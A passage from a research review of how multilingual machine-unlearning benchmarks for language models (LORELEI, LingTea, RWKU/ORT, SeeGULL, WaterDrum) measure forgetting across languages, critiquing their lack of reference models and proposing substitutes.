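| LORELEI, from the beginning of a document | Qwen3 | 0.89 | 2.6% |
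| LORELEI, from the interior | Tiny Aya | 0.73 | 2.0% |
| LORELEI, from the interior | Qwen3 | 0.88 | 0.9% |

COVER helped much less on the news documents than on TOFU. For a deletion request, the access that remains matters more than the size of that improvement. With an average trio, the models kept at least 70 percent of their access to the news documents in the other languages, compared with half or less for TOFU. Part of this gap may come from the different sets of languages used.

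The length of the texts doesn't seem to explain the gap, because LUME, a benchmark of short stories and of real and invented biographies, also consists of documents, and its results are close to TOFU's. The gap may instead arise because the likelihood of a news text depends heavily on its exact wording. Unlearning the Spanish wording of an article need not affect the Bengali wording, even if both report the same facts. If so, the LORELEI scores are better evidence of whether a model can reproduce protected text than of whether it can recall facts.

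Compared with an average trio, COVER also lowered chrF++ scores on retained documents, by 5.6 points for Tiny Aya's text and 1.8 points for Qwen3's. Each LORELEI figure is an average of only two training runs.

### Real sentences without a teaching step

Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, did not first teach the models the material to be forgotten. They took 32 sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of human translations, and tried to remove them from existing models in ten languages at once. They measured memorization accuracy, the share of tokens in a sentence that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. The table gives the results, in percent, of applying their method, LingTea, to BLOOM (3 billion parameters).

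| Languages | Sentences to forget, before | After | Other sentences, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.8 | 17.8 | 36.6 | 35.5 |
| Five high-resource languages | 35.1 | 21.0 | 35.7 | 34.9 |
| Four low-resource languages | 27.2 | 17.0 | 27.0 | 24.9 |

Before unlearning, the model predicted the sentences to be forgotten no better than other sentences from the same collection. Its accuracy of about 36 percent probably reflects ordinary skill at predicting English, so the model may never have memorized these sentences. After unlearning, it predicted them far worse. Their perplexity in English rose from 42 to about 21 million, while that of the other sentences rose only from 43 to 51. The experiment shows that LingTea can suppress chosen sentences in several languages, but it is weak evidence that LingTea removes memories.

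Choi and colleagues also used 32 real facts in nine languages from the BMLAMA-53 dataset. One model they tested, the 564-million-parameter XGLM, ranked the right answer first for only nine of the 32 facts (28 percent) in English and for 14 percent in high-resource languages, so for most of the facts there was nothing to forget. The "Oracle" in their results is LingTea applied to one language at a time, not a reference model.

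### Two hundred famous people

ORT, the benchmark that Ye and colleagues use to compare question formats, takes its 200 people from RWKU. To choose them, Jin and colleagues started with a public ranking of famous people and kept the 200 whose Wikipedia pages had the most views.

They then checked that models knew these people. GPT-4 wrote questions from the Wikipedia pages, and the team kept only the questions that Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) answered correctly. In a separate check, three models reproduced descriptions of the 200 people more accurately than descriptions from little-read Wikipedia pages or from pages too new to be in the models' training data.

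Keeping only the questions a model answers correctly also keeps some lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 500 of 1,000 questions and guesses 10 percent of the rest correctly. The filter keeps 550 questions, 50 of them lucky guesses. If researchers translate these questions into German, and the model still knows the 500 answers but has to guess again on the other 50, it will answer about 505 correctly, or 92 percent, before any unlearning. A real translated test would probably start lower, because the filter tests only whether Llama knew the facts in English.

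Ye and colleagues reworked RWKU's questions into ORT's additional formats and measured the probability of the correct answers before unlearning. Llama 3's average probability was 46 percent on plain questions, 77 percent on fill-in-the-blank questions and 71 percent on multiple choice. They take these figures to confirm that the model had the knowledge. The evidence is weak for some items because the question reveals much of the answer. One fill-in-the-blank question gives King's full name and date of birth and says that he "is an American ___", where the expected word is "author". A model trained on no text about King could still produce that word fairly often.

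RWKU has no reference model and treats any lower score on the forgotten facts as better, so it can reward a model for avoiding the right answers. ORT has the same problem because it reports only how far the probability fell. ORT's main results also cover only the first 100 people, each removed separately, and all its questions are in English.

### Stereotypes, where no answer is correct

*Multilingual Amnesia* also tests associations that Aya Expanse already had, in the same ten languages as its TOFU experiment. The questions come from SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes about people from 178 countries. One begins "I know a person who is 'wealthy'" and asks who the person is. The options are South Korean (the stereotype), Liberian, Algerian, Cocos Island and "Unknown".

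No nationality is correct here, so the researchers defined success as fewer stereotyped answers and more "Unknown" answers. They lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer and trained the model to give a neutral one. They also kept its output on unrelated questions close to the original model's, so that it wouldn't answer "Unknown" to everything.

Unlearning in English substantially reduced stereotyped answers in all ten languages, whereas forgetting in the TOFU experiment stayed mostly in the source language. The SeeGULL training taught the model to prefer the reply "Unknown", and that habit may carry over to other languages more easily than the loss of a fact. The results therefore don't show that unlearning transfers better for real associations than for invented facts. The model could still associate South Koreans with wealth and answer accordingly when "Unknown" isn't an option.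 Asking the same questions with and without that option would help distinguish a learned habit from a lost association.

The amount of bias before unlearning also varied by language, which the researchers say makes transfer hard to judge. Suppose the model picks the stereotype from five options 60 percent of the time in one language and 25 percent in another, and both rates fall to 20 percent. Both are now at chance level, although one fell by 40 points and the other by 5. A stereotype may also be common in English text and rare in Hindi text, so translating the question doesn't guarantee an equivalent test.

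### Substitutes for the reference model

The model's score before unlearning is always available and can replace the fine-tuned model's score, but it can't show how well a model without the fact would do. If the unlearned model scores at least as well as a model without the fact would, residual access is at most the unlearned score divided by the original score. A fall from 60 to 24 percent therefore means a residual access of at most 0.40, and it would be zero if a model without the fact also scored 24 percent.

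To estimate the missing score, researchers can ask the model about comparable people it never learned about. For King, they could ask the same questions, in the same languages, about little-known American writers born in the 1940s. They shouldn't choose people because the model answers wrongly about them, since that would remove the lucky guesses they want to measure. People with little-read Wikipedia pages aren't ideal either, because those pages probably appeared in the model's training data, if only a few times.

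Using facts from after the training cutoff gives a firmer guarantee that the model hasn't seen them. CLLPU does this with topics that arose after the release of Llama 3.1. The date of the fact matters more than the date of the page, because a new Wikipedia page can cover a subject that has been on the web for years. Recent facts may also be harder to guess because names, events and vocabulary change. They are useful for checking whether the scorer accepts wrong answers, but they may underestimate how often a model would guess correctly about an older subject.

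The table shows how the choice of substitute affects the result in an imaginary Hindi test, where the original model scores 60 percent and the unlearned model 24 percent.

| Substitute | Assumed score without the fact | Residual access |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the model's own earlier score | 0% | 0.40 at most |
| Facts from after the cutoff | 6% | 0.33 |
| Comparable unknown people | 12% | 0.25 |

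If the substitutes disagree this much, a study should report the range. Each language needs its own comparison.

Questions about comparable people whom the model does know can show whether unlearning damaged similar knowledge, but not how a model would answer if it had never read about the removed people. *RepSelect* (2026), for example, removes knowledge of the first ten people on RWKU's list together and uses the next ten as the retain set.

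*WaterDrum* avoids retraining by using text watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that a program can detect. If the model's output still contains the pattern from the forget set, that text still has some influence on the model. The owner has to add the watermark before training, so the method doesn't work for pages a model was already trained on. A watermark in English wording might also disappear when the model gives the same fact in Hindi.

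The closest equivalent to a true reference model would come from pretraining a small model twice, once on all the data and once without the documents that mention the person. The filter for those documents would have to catch every spelling and alias in every language. If it caught "Stephen King" but missed 斯蒂芬·金, the reference model could still learn about him from Chinese text, and some of that knowledge could carry over to English.

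### Whether results from invented facts carry over

With real facts too, a good result in the source language can probably hide leaks in other languages. A famous person's details are more like the facts that Skow and colleagues taught in six languages than those they taught in one, and unlearning in English alone left most of the access to the six-language facts intact. The LORELEI results suggest the same, although they too depend on fine-tuning.

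The size of the leak is much less likely to carry over. In these experiments, a model typically sees each invented fact about five times, in nearly the same words and at the end of its training. It may have read about King thousands of times in different words, which could give it more ways to recall the same fact. TOFU may represent a private person mentioned on one web page better than RWKU does, although the model may have read that page only once.

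Multilingual tests of pretraining knowledge could settle some of this, but no multilingual version of RWKU or WMDP appears to have been published. Neither benchmark needs a teaching step. *ICCU* (2026) notes that models already have much of WMDP's hazardous knowledge from pretraining, and *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that teaching RWKU's facts first would defeat its purpose. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes MUSE as drawing on the Harry Potter books and BBC News, so a multilingual version would also need to establish whether a model has memorized the published translations. The closest test to a multilingual WMDP is the set of chemistry questions in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, which serves as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge, but it involved a teaching step.

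Bronec and Helcl plan a dataset with two parts. One would contain real facts from Wikimedia in parallel translations, to test knowledge from pretraining. The other would contain invented personal details, which models would first have to learn. They intend to start with European languages, including Czech, Slovak, Norwegian and Greek, and to have people check 1,000 examples in each language. Running the same unlearning methods on both parts would show whether the methods that work best on invented details also work best on real facts.
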